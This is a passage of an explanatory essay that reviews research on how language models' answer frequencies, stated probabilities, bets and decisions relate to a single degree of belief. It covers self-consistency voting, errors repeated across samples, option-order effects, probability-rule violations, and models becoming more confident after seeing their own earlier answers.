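These figures have some weaknesses, because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions they used, and some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with fixed model versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but were not more accurate. Ding also ran a small test of newer models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of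 questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Ding also tested whether models' answers depend on the order of the options. A model with a high credence in the content of option C should still choose that content when it appears as option A. Ding put the options for 48 questions in different orders and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models also chose D less often than the other letters, whatever D contained. Some answers that looked settled must therefore have depended partly on the order of the options, not just on the model's credence in their content.

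Voting can also lower the chance of a right answer on most questions in a benchmark while slightly raising the average score. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models released in 2024. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The earlier example shows how this can happen. Voting lowers the concentrated model's chance of a right answer by about 30 percentage points and raises the scattered model's by about 59, so one gain can make up for nearly two losses.

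### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if the model gives it with greedy decoding and again in each of 15 samples, even if the wording differs. They compared how well several methods could tell right answers from these errors and from errors that varied between samples.

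For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors, which is slightly worse than guessing. The results were similar for three other models and on trivia questions. This failure follows partly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is 0 when all samples agree. P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.76 on errors that varied, although its definition doesn't imply that it would.

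The study also found that, within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking for agreement therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which hides some disagreement between samples. Suppose a model answers in one token, and at temperature 1 it gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer the other 10%. The chance that fifteen samples are all wrong is then about 21%. At temperature 0.5, the odds of the wrong answer rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the chance that all fifteen are wrong rises to about 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent might therefore have shown disagreement between samples at a higher temperature.

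Newer models make such errors too, although the evidence is limited. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined trivia questions that models had answered wrongly and drew three more answers to each question. All three repeated the original error on four of the nine questions a DeepSeek model had missed and two of the eight a Sonnet model had missed.

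Asking a different model may help catch errors that one model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding found more overlap between models from different companies. On the 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as chance would predict. The two results are compatible because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options.

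### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that written reasoning concentrates a model's errors on fewer wrong answers, even though it gives the model more ways to go wrong. The study used two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, that can answer with or without reasoning first. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question in each mode, which varied the reasoning while keeping the weights the same.

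His measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, coincide. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a question and $n_a$ of them are the answer $a$, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

Six wrong answers that split into groups of 3, 2 and 1 score 0.27, and six identical ones score 1. The table shows the larger model's average score on five benchmarks.

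| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (math competition) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The smaller model's averages also rose on all five benchmarks. A preference for certain option letters can't easily explain the increases, because each model had the same weights and answer options in both modes.

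Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so its remaining errors tend to be on different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes produced at least two wrong answers. The rate of coincidence rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. The large increase for AMC in the table is the least reliable, since only seven of its questions qualified.

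Higher accuracy offset the effect of concentrated errors on voting. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, so concentrated errors could outvote the right answer on fewer questions. Agreement remained a good guide to correctness on MATH-500. For the 8-billion-weight model, its AUROC was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much agreement on wrong answers chance alone would produce. They estimated how often a model gave each answer to a question, simulated independent draws at those rates, and compared the simulated agreement with that in the real samples. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement behind wrong majorities.

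Using Ding's data, the simulation for GPT-4.1 reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The participants' different prompts may explain the remaining agreement, because each prompt has its own answer distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that letting the rates differ between runs more than closed the gap.

A second sample therefore doesn't corroborate the first the way a second witness would. The earlier example of 101 people judging a question relied on their making mistakes independently. Samples from one model are drawn independently, but they all come from the same distribution. If that distribution favors a wrong answer, drawing more samples will only make that answer's lead clearer.

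### Dissenting samples that commit to their answers

Even when a model's samples disagree, each one may look certain. Bahuguna measured the difference in log probability, in nats, between the option letter Qwen2.5-7B gave after writing out its reasoning and the next most likely letter. A 60/40 split between two letters would give a difference of 0.41.

The samples of most interest are the dissenting ones, whose answers differed from the most common answer to the same question. Bahuguna set a threshold of 15 nats in advance and tested it on 69 held-out questions. The median for dissenting samples was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one in favor of the letter given. At least three-quarters exceeded 10 nats, or about 22,000 to 1. Bahuguna concludes that the model favors its answer as strongly in dissenting samples as in agreeing ones.

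This pattern fits the earlier hypothesis that each instance holds a firm belief, but that the beliefs differ between instances. If every instance had a credence of 0.6 in the same answer when it responded, and its token probabilities expressed that credence, the odds of that answer would be close to 1.5 to 1 each time. If the instances had instead formed opposite beliefs, a 60/40 split in their answers would show how often the model's reasoning leads to each belief.

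However, the odds may only show that the reasoning determines the last token, as Welch and colleagues argued about models that answer questions about images. Suppose a passage ends, "This rules out A, B and D, so the correct option is". A competent reader can predict the next letter even if they think the argument is wrong. Pretraining trains a language model to make this kind of prediction, so it would give C very high odds whether or not it had any belief about the question.

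Bahuguna's own interpretation is similar. He describes the answer token as a nearly automatic readout of an answer already fixed in the reasoning, though he says he inferred this and did not observe it. A researcher could test the idea by giving the same passage to a model that usually answers the question differently. If that model also assigned enormous odds to the same letter, the odds would reflect the passage more than any model's beliefs.

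Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, interrupted reasoning models at many points in a run and made them give an answer. In the first tenth of a run, two wordings of the request for an answer produced different answers 54% of the time. By the final third, the figure was 16%. The answers therefore seem to settle as the models write, which could happen either because an instance is forming a belief or because the text increasingly determines its own ending.

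Three matching answers in a row from one unfinished run were also a poor sign that the model had settled on an answer. For one model on MATH-500, such answers were right about half the time, while the same runs were right 91% of the time if left to finish. Mo and colleagues examined 134 cases in which repeated answers from an unfinished run matched but were wrong, and judged that the model had settled on the wrong answer in only about a quarter of them.

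Certainty at the last token is also a poor guide to which run to trust. Across all 198 questions, 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones exceeded 10 nats, but when Bahuguna compared right and wrong answers to the same question, he found no detectable difference. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of model, benchmark and method for weighting votes by confidence, and none was significantly better than counting every sample equally. Since a firm belief can be false, these results don't rule out beliefs that differ by instance.

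### What agreement establishes

High agreement shows that a model concentrates its probability on one answer to a particular prompt under particular settings. With enough samples, a researcher can also be nearly sure which answer is the most common. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that keeps the chance of misidentifying the most common answer below any chosen limit, which it describes as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". The number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers' probabilities, so a 51/49 split takes about a hundred times as many samples as a 60/40 split.

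We can infer high credence from high agreement only if we assume sampling faithfulness. Lower temperatures, reward training and a preference for certain option letters can raise agreement without giving the model any more reason to be confident.

Agreement between samples doesn't establish that an answer is true, even if the model believes it. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own majority answers across differently drawn versions of the same charts. This rewarded agreement without checking whether the answers were right, and accuracy fell in all five runs.

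Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Stopping early only requires predicting which answer would win the full vote, and a clear early lead is good evidence of that even when the winning answer is wrong.

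## Whether one degree of belief explains answers, stated probabilities and decisions

If the 60/40 split in the running example expresses a credence of 0.6 in "yes", that credence should also explain the model's other behavior, including the stated probabilities and bets described earlier. It should also fit the model's answers to related questions, so the model's credence in anything that follows from "yes" should be at least 0.6.

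People often fail tests like these. Their choices change with the wording of a question and their stated probabilities are sometimes inconsistent, yet their beliefs still explain much of what they do. A few mismatches therefore don't prove that a model has no belief. Researchers have to measure how much of its behavior a single degree of belief can explain.

### One number behind sixteen responses

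Smolin and Wilder do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a model's credence as a hidden number, estimate it from some of the model's responses, and use it to predict the others. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- the profile of a patient who may have chronic kidney disease
- the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf
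- a description of a survey experiment, where the model has to judge which of two groups gave the higher average response

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, once each, in separate conversations at temperature 1. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decision prompts specified when to choose "yes" in one of three formats. For example, the model might be told to screen anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of disease, told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise. In all three examples, "yes" is the better choice when the probability of disease is above one in three, so a consistent decision-maker would give the same answer to each.

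In their statistical model, each case has a hidden credence $z$ between 0 and 1, and the odds that the language model chooses "yes" are

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = A\left(\frac{z}{1-z}\right)^{\beta}$$

$A$ and $\beta$ depend on the prompt but are the same for every case, so only $z$ can explain why a model treats two patients differently. Because $\beta$ is always positive, a higher credence makes "yes" more likely. Stated probabilities scatter around $z$. These restrictions matter because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode any behavior in a single number.

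If $A$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the probability of "yes" equals $z$, as sampling faithfulness requires. A higher $\beta$ exaggerates the model's preference, as a lower temperature does. For example, a $\beta$ of 10 turns a credence of 0.6 into a 98% chance of "yes".

### How well one number predicts behavior

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on about 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each test case, they estimated $z$ from the three probability questions alone and predicted the 13 decisions. They also predicted the probability answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, which extends the AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, so random guessing again scores 0.5.

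Predictability generally rose with capability across the nine models, which ranged from Gemma 3 4B, small enough to run on a laptop, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Highly capable models had concordances between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. Weaker models did much worse.

Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions. This is evidence against one kind of fragmentation, in which a model uses one belief when it places bets and another when it gives advice. If the model did this, two numbers should have predicted its behavior better than one.

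For the most capable models, the predictions also held in new decision formats and domains. When the researchers fitted the formula on two of the three formats, or two of the three domains, and predicted choices in the third, the AUROC stayed close to 1. Weaker models' choices were harder to predict this way, partly because these models responded differently to equivalent instructions. For instance, the probability of disease often had to be higher for them to accept a bet than to follow a stated threshold. The strongest model showed little of this inconsistency.

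For the best models, a single stated probability recovered most of the information about $z$. It gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other responses together. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary. These results support Wagner and Abend's advice to ask for a probability, at least with capable models.

These results are less informative about what a belief is. An 80-year-old with diabetes is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 30-year-old, so even a model following a crude checklist would state a higher probability for the older patient and more often recommend screening. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. But the findings are evidence against the view that a capable model's answers, stated probabilities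 and decisions are unrelated pieces of text.

### Why the number can differ from the answer frequency

The study shows how choices depend on credence across many cases, but it did not measure answer frequencies for individual cases, because each model saw each prompt only once. Stronger models came closer to following a threshold, almost always choosing "yes" when $z$ was above some value and "no" when it was below, which corresponds to a high $\beta$.

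With a $\beta$ of 10 and an $A$ of 1, a model that answers "yes" in 60% of samples has a credence of only about 0.51. Its answers split because it considers both answers almost equally likely. A single credence can therefore explain a model's behavior even when sampling faithfulness is false. The more reliably a model chooses the answer it thinks more likely, as Horowitz's guesser does, the less its answer frequencies resemble its credences.

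The prompts in this study required written reasoning before a decision. Calibration results for base models suggest that $\beta$ may well be close to 1 when a base model answers a factual question in one token. The same 60/40 split in answers could then indicate a credence of 0.6 in one model and 0.51 in another.

### Whether the belief belongs to the model or the instance

Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a model's credence depends on the reasoning it happens to write. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each case. At this stage they asked how likely the event was, but not for a number. They then continued each passage in five separate runs, asking for a numerical probability in each. This gave 750 stated probabilities per model in each domain.

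Two runs on the same case stated more similar probabilities when they started with the same passage of reasoning, so the reasoning did make a difference. The starting passage accounted for about half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a case.

That share doesn't measure how far apart the instances were, but another study allows a rough estimate. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had models estimate the same patient's risk five times and found that the estimates had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If half of that variance came from the reasoning, the typical estimates after different passages would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so would repeated estimates after the same passage. Differences of this size are more like small differences of opinion than opposite convictions.

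Small differences in credence can still produce opposite answers. Suppose the instances' credences in "yes" average 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each instance gives whichever answer it considers more likely. About 60% will answer "yes" and 40% "no". Most instances would be close to undecided, but someone who saw only the answers might think the model was deeply divided.

A further experiment used 20 passages per case and followed each passage with all 16 prompts. The researchers predicted a run's responses from other responses that followed either the same passage or a different passage about the same case. Responses that followed a different passage usually had some predictive value, so instances with the same weights and the same case tend to have similar beliefs. Responses that followed the same passage were generally better predictors, sometimes by a large margin.

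It can therefore be useful to locate the belief in either the weights or the instance. The weights and the prompt seem to fix a rough assessment, which each instance then adjusts as it reasons. Part of that adjustment may not deserve to be called belief, because the passage may largely determine the number that follows, as it can with a final answer letter. The experiment also covered only two models, neither the strongest in the study.

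### Judgments that break the rules of probability

Other researchers have tested models against the rules of probability and found many violations. In January 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA 2 about pairs of future events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For any events A and B, coherent probabilities satisfy

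$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

When the models' answers to separate questions were combined in formulas that should total zero, the total was generally above zero. The errors nearly vanished in formulas with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, and they grew with the number of extra added terms. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. Larger models made smaller errors.

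Zhu and Griffiths show that reports like these can come from coherent probabilities. In one theory of human judgment, a person draws $n$ mental samples of an event with an underlying probability $\theta$ and combines them with a prior assumption that pulls every estimate toward 50%. If $m$ is the strength of that assumption, the average report is

$$\frac{n\theta + m}{n + 2m}$$

With eight samples and $m = 1$, the average report is $0.8\theta + 0.1$. Suppose the underlying probabilities of the three events in the formula are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, which are coherent. The average reports are then 0.34, 0.34 and 0.58, so their total in the formula is 0.10 instead of 0.

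Random error alone would not have this effect, because unbiased errors cancel out on average. The models also broke the rules at temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no randomness. Something must have systematically distorted their reports, their underlying probabilities or both. Across five repetitions at temperature 1, the reports varied most near 50% and least near 0 and 100%, as people's do.

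Matta and colleagues tested answer frequencies instead of stated probabilities. In their main experiments, they sampled a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion weights 16 times per question and took the share of samples that gave an answer as the model's confidence in it. They used two-step questions, such as "Who is the mayor of the town where this novelist was born?" Anyone who can answer this can also name the mayor when told the town, so confidence in the second step alone should be at least as high as confidence in the full question. It was lower on 31.0% of questions. For five other models, this share was between 14% and 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points.

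The violation rate for the Qwen model's stated probabilities was only 4.9%, but this is misleading. When the researchers asked after each sample how likely the answer was to be correct, the model nearly always gave a probability close to 1. Such probabilities seldom violate the rule about two-step questions, but they badly violate the rule that the probabilities of incompatible answers can't add up to more than 1. When the samples for a factual question contained several different answers, the model gave each a high probability, and the totals averaged about 6.

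This result fits the hypothesis that each instance firmly believes its own answer, but it would also occur if the model tended to endorse whatever answer was already in the conversation. Smolin and Wilder asked for a probability without first making the model commit to an answer, which may be one reason the probabilities they obtained were much more informative.

### How much of the incoherence could be noise

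Matta and colleagues also asked the Qwen model for 1,500 facts in two wordings each. Its confidence differed by an average of 0.163 between wordings. But 16 samples give only a rough estimate of a frequency, so two sets of samples from the same prompt would differ too. If the true frequency is $p$, the difference between two estimates from $n$ samples has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

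If the true frequency of an answer is 60%, the difference between two independent estimates of it, each from 16 samples, has a standard deviation of 0.173 and an average size of about 0.14. Most of the reported 0.163 could therefore be sampling noise.

The table shows the same comparison for the other two measures. The last column shows values for a hypothetical model that is perfectly coherent and gives its leading answer to the full question 60% of the time.

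| Measure | Reported | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between two wordings | 0.163 | 0.14 |
| Average difference between confidence in a two-step question and the product of the confidences in its steps | 0.257 | 0.13 |
| Questions on which the model seems more confident in the full question than in its second step | 31% | 43% if the true confidences are equal; 32% if the second step's is 5 points higher |

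The violation rate is the most sensitive to noise because it counts any difference in the wrong direction, however small. Even a model with a true confidence of 90% in both the full question and the second step would appear to break the rule on 38% of questions. The rate would be close to 0 only if the samples were nearly unanimous.

Noise accounts for only about half of the 0.257. With 16 usable samples, it also can't by itself produce an average difference between wordings much above 0.14, whatever the true frequencies are. Real differences averaging about 9 percentage points, combined with that much noise, would produce the reported 0.163. If the model's answers were usually near-unanimous, noise would contribute less, so the real differences would have to be larger.

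Matta and colleagues attribute the difference between wordings to independent sampling for each prompt, but they argue that the violations in general are not noise. In a smaller test of other models, they measured the range between the highest and lowest confidence across several wordings of each fact. If this range came from noise, it should halve when the number of samples rises from 4 to 16, but it grew by 16%.

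The ranges are good evidence that some models are sensitive to wording. With about six wordings per fact and true frequencies of 60%, noise alone would give a range of about 0.31. Noise could therefore explain the ranges of three of the nine models, which were between 0.25 and 0.32, but not those of the other six, which were between 0.50 and 0.68.

Researchers could settle the matter by collecting two sets of answers to the same wording. Any difference between the two sets would be noise, and only larger differences would count against the model. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) similarly warns that it is hard to separate changes in a model's beliefs over a conversation from sampling artifacts when researchers have only samples.

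### What a genuine violation shows

Matta and colleagues point out that a violation that remains after thousands of samples has two possible explanations. The model's credences may be incoherent, or they may be coherent but its answer frequencies don't match them.

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in the answer to a full question and 0.7 in the answer to its second step. If the first prompt leads the model to pick its favored answer nearly every time, while the second leads it to answer in proportion to its credence, it might give those answers 95% and 70% of the time. These frequencies break the rule even though the model's credences are coherent.

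To tell the explanations apart, Matta and colleagues propose blaming the model's beliefs if a measure of confidence is unaffected by rewording but still breaks the rules of probability. The answer frequencies in their study changed with wording, so by this criterion the 31% can't be attributed to the model's beliefs, though elsewhere the researchers describe it as a failure of the model.

The two-step test can also fail a coherent model. Suppose a model wrongly assigns 90% probability to the novelist having been born in Paris, and it can name the mayor of Paris. It will answer the full question with high confidence. The second-step question names her real birthplace, a village whose mayor the model can't identify, so its confidence drops. The two confidence levels are consistent because they concern the mayors of different towns. The rule applies only if the model's answer to the full question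 relies on the correct first step. The test that multiplies the confidences in the two steps has the same problem, since it uses the model's confidence in the correct birthplace even when the model's answer to the full question is based on another town.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that models' stated probabilities often broke the rules of probability when the researchers collected them in separate conversations, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. Within a conversation, a model can use its earlier numbers to make the next one fit, so coherence there may reflect skill at arithmetic as much as a stable belief. Separate conversations are the stricter test, but they also add variation between instances of the model.

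### Bets that contradict beliefs

Comparing a model's answer distribution with its bets on the same question would make the running example easier to interpret. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for seven models on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

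The researchers measured each model's belief in two ways. They asked for a one-letter answer, T or F, and read the probability of each letter, which gives the answer distribution without sampling. They also asked the model to state a probability. In a separate prompt, they told the model the current market probability and asked it to bet part of $100 according to its own estimate. A model with a credence of 0.6 should bet on "yes" when the market probability is 0.5. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, it should stake $20.

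No model bet on the side favored by its measured belief more than 79% of the time, however the researchers measured belief. The GPT models often bet against their measured beliefs on most questions. Yet the models' bets were fairly consistent. The directions of bets made under two different instructions about risk had a correlation of about 85% to 90%. An inability to follow the betting rules doesn't explain the mismatch either. On fair coin tosses, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side.

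Variation between instances could explain some of the reversals. Suppose a model's estimates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the market probability is 55%. In about 31% of conversations, the estimate will fall below 55%, and the model will bet on "no", consistent with that estimate. The researchers counted only the direction of the bet, so a reversal on a close call like this counted as much as one on a question where the model strongly disagreed with the market.

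This kind of noise can bring agreement down toward 50% but not below it, so something else must explain the GPT models' results, possibly the betting prompt. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print includes a worked example of a bet on "yes" but none of a bet on "no", whereas their coin-toss prompt had both. A model that relied on the example would make bets that agreed with each other but not with its beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that poor methods of measuring confidence may have caused some of the inconsistencies.

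They found a closer link between answer frequencies and behavior in another experiment. They sampled three open-weight models 100 times per question and then challenged their answers, for example by telling them that the answer was incorrect. A model that is really uncertain about an answer should abandon it more readily. The rank correlation between a model's answer frequency and how often it kept its answer averaged between 0.57 and 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, but ranged from almost 0 to 0.99 across sets of questions. Answer frequencies therefore predicted how models responded to challenges, as well as what they would answer if sampled again, but not reliably.

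### Decisions that contain extra information

Yamin and colleagues looked for inconsistencies that don't depend on a model's attitude to risk. They gave patient descriptions from four medical datasets to four model setups, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. In separate conversations, the models stated the probability of a condition and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

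If a stated probability includes everything the model believes about whether a patient is ill, also knowing the model's decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill. For example, among patients the model gives a 30% chance of being ill, those it diagnoses should be ill no more often than those it doesn't. All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed this test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

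A model with one coherent belief could fail this test if its reports were noisy. Two imprecise thermometers in the same room will give slightly different readings, and reading both tells you more about the room's temperature than reading one. Similarly, if a stated probability is a noisy reading of a model's credence, a decision made in another conversation is a second reading and will add information. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the test that used their estimate of $z$ from all 16 responses instead of one stated number. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% on their scale. However, the estimate of $z$ already included the decision they were testing, which made the test easier to pass.

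Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model more often made the decision suited to an ill patient when it stated a higher probability of illness. It clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama 4 Scout on a dataset about fever. The other six were compatible with a weaker version of this rule.

The models were worse at following a rule that links overall risk to the risks within groups. If a patient's age is unknown, the probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities at each age, weighted by how likely each age is. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently best. A model can therefore act fairly reliably on its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with each other.

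### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Zhu and Griffiths tested models from 2023, and most of those in the betting study date from 2024. Smolin and Wilder's best results come from much newer models, and the weaker models they tested showed some of the same inconsistencies as the earlier studies found. Capability doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since the stronger models in Yamin and colleagues' study had no clear advantage on the rule about groups.

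The tasks also differ. A patient profile or a game transcript puts the relevant evidence in the prompt, so every instance starts from the same facts. A two-step factual question depends on what the model can recall, and a small change of wording may change which facts it recalls. Fragmentation is most plausible on questions that depend on recall, so it would mostly go undetected in Smolin and Wilder's cases.

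Whether a model reasons before answering also matters. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts all asked for reasoning first, whereas the betting study used one-letter answers that could not include any. Pal and colleagues used the same kind of answer to test how models revise the probability of diabetes after seeing new measurements. The revised probabilities differed by roughly 24 to 50 percentage points from those implied by the models' other estimates. *From Prompts to Posteriors* likewise found that models without reasoning were poor at revising probabilities given evidence.

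The most important difference is the standard for success. Smolin and Wilder test whether one number predicts behavior better than chance, and by how much, and they allow for noise in every response. Tests of probability rules usually require exact agreement. A model whose reported probabilities were always off from its credence by 10 points, sometimes above and sometimes below, could do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

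For capable models judging evidence in front of them, a single degree of belief with some noise better explains how their stated probabilities and decisions relate. The case is weaker for short factual questions like the one in the running example. A direct test would take one such question and repeatedly measure the model's answer distribution, stated probabilities, bets at several prices and answers to the negated question. Repeating each prompt unchanged would show how much disagreement to expect from noise, and only disagreement beyond that would count against a single degree of belief.

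## What happens when a model sees its own earlier answers

When a researcher samples one prompt a hundred times, the model generates each answer without access to the others. If 60 answers are "yes" and 40 are "no", the model never has to respond to the contradiction. Researchers can change this by copying earlier answers into the prompt and measuring the effect on the model's probabilities.

### What an uncertain believer should do

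Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in "yes" and gives "yes" as its one-token answer with probability 0.6. If the sampled answer then appears in the prompt, it shows only how the random draw came out, which is no evidence about the question. Someone who is 60% sure and lets a random number generator choose her answer has no reason to become surer after seeing the result. The model's credence in "yes" should likewise stay at 0.6, whether the sampled answer was "yes" or "no".

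An earlier answer that the model reached through written reasoning can be evidence, even if the prompt leaves out the reasoning. Suppose the model's credence in "yes" is 0.6 before reasoning, and its reasoned answers to such questions are right 80% of the time, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, seeing an earlier "yes" should raise that credence to 0.86, and seeing a "no" should lower it to 0.27.

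A weaker condition applies in both cases. The average credence after seeing an answer, weighted by the probability of each answer, must equal the credence before:

$$c = P(\text{yes})\,c_{\text{yes}} + P(\text{no})\,c_{\text{no}}$$

Here $c$ is the credence in "yes" at the start, and $c_{\text{yes}}$ and $c_{\text{no}}$ are the credences after seeing each answer. This is the *martingale condition*, named after the mathematical term for a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. If seeing its own "yes" raises the model's credence from 0.6 to 0.75, seeing its own "no" must lower it to 0.375, because 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.6. If the credence rose after "yes" but stayed at 0.6 after "no", the model could predict that seeing its answer would raise its credence on average, so its credence should already have been higher.

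Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call violations of this condition "introspective hallucinations", because the model changes its predictions by querying itself. They showed older models 50 simulated coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. Most models roughly met the condition over the next 25 tosses, although GPT-4 did not for some coins. Violations were more common when the models generated 100 tosses.

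Violating the martingale condition is evidence against a single coherent credence, but meeting it does not prove that a model has a belief. An urn of colored balls has no beliefs and can still meet the condition. In one example, the urn starts with three white balls and two black ones, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The chance of drawing white is 60% at first. It rises to 67% after a white ball and falls to 50% after a black one, which averages to 60% when weighted by the chance of each draw. The proportion of white balls eventually settles down, though at a different value each time someone starts again.

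### One visible answer makes a model more confident

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested how a model reacts to seeing its own earlier answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for each of 2,000 cities, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two answers. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx".

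When the first answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its average confidence in that answer stayed within 0.001 of the original level. When the answer was visible, confidence rose by about 0.21, and the model never changed its answer. Seeing the answer gave the model no new evidence, because the answers involved no written reasoning. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

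(The researchers calculated confidence at a temperature of 3.3, which made it match the model's accuracy best. On that scale, a 60/40 split at temperature 1 corresponds to a confidence of only 53%.)

This rise does not by itself violate the martingale condition, because Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in whichever answer the model had chosen. In the worked example, credence in "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.75 after a "yes", and credence in "no" rises from 0.4 to 0.625 after a "no". Confidence in the chosen answer rises in both cases, but the average credence in "yes", weighted by the probability of each answer, stays at 0.6. A boost of 0.21 for both answers would violate the condition, because credence in "yes" would be 0.81 after a "yes" and 0.39 after a "no", for a weighted average of 0.64.

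The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer 33% of the time with the first answer visible and 31% with it hidden. A rational believer would be influenced by the other model's answer but not by its own, since another model might know something that Gemma does not, while Gemma's own random draw adds no information.

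Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. Simple copying does not explain it, because when the researchers replaced the model's visible answer with the wrong one in a task about which of two numbers was even, the model switched away from that answer about three-quarters of the time. The drive may come from pretraining, since people in ordinary text usually stand by what they have just said.

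Two runs that start with the same credence but sample opposite answers could therefore each become more confident in their own answer as the conversation continues. The runs would then hold different firm beliefs, even though their first answers differed only by chance.

### A hundred answers in one context

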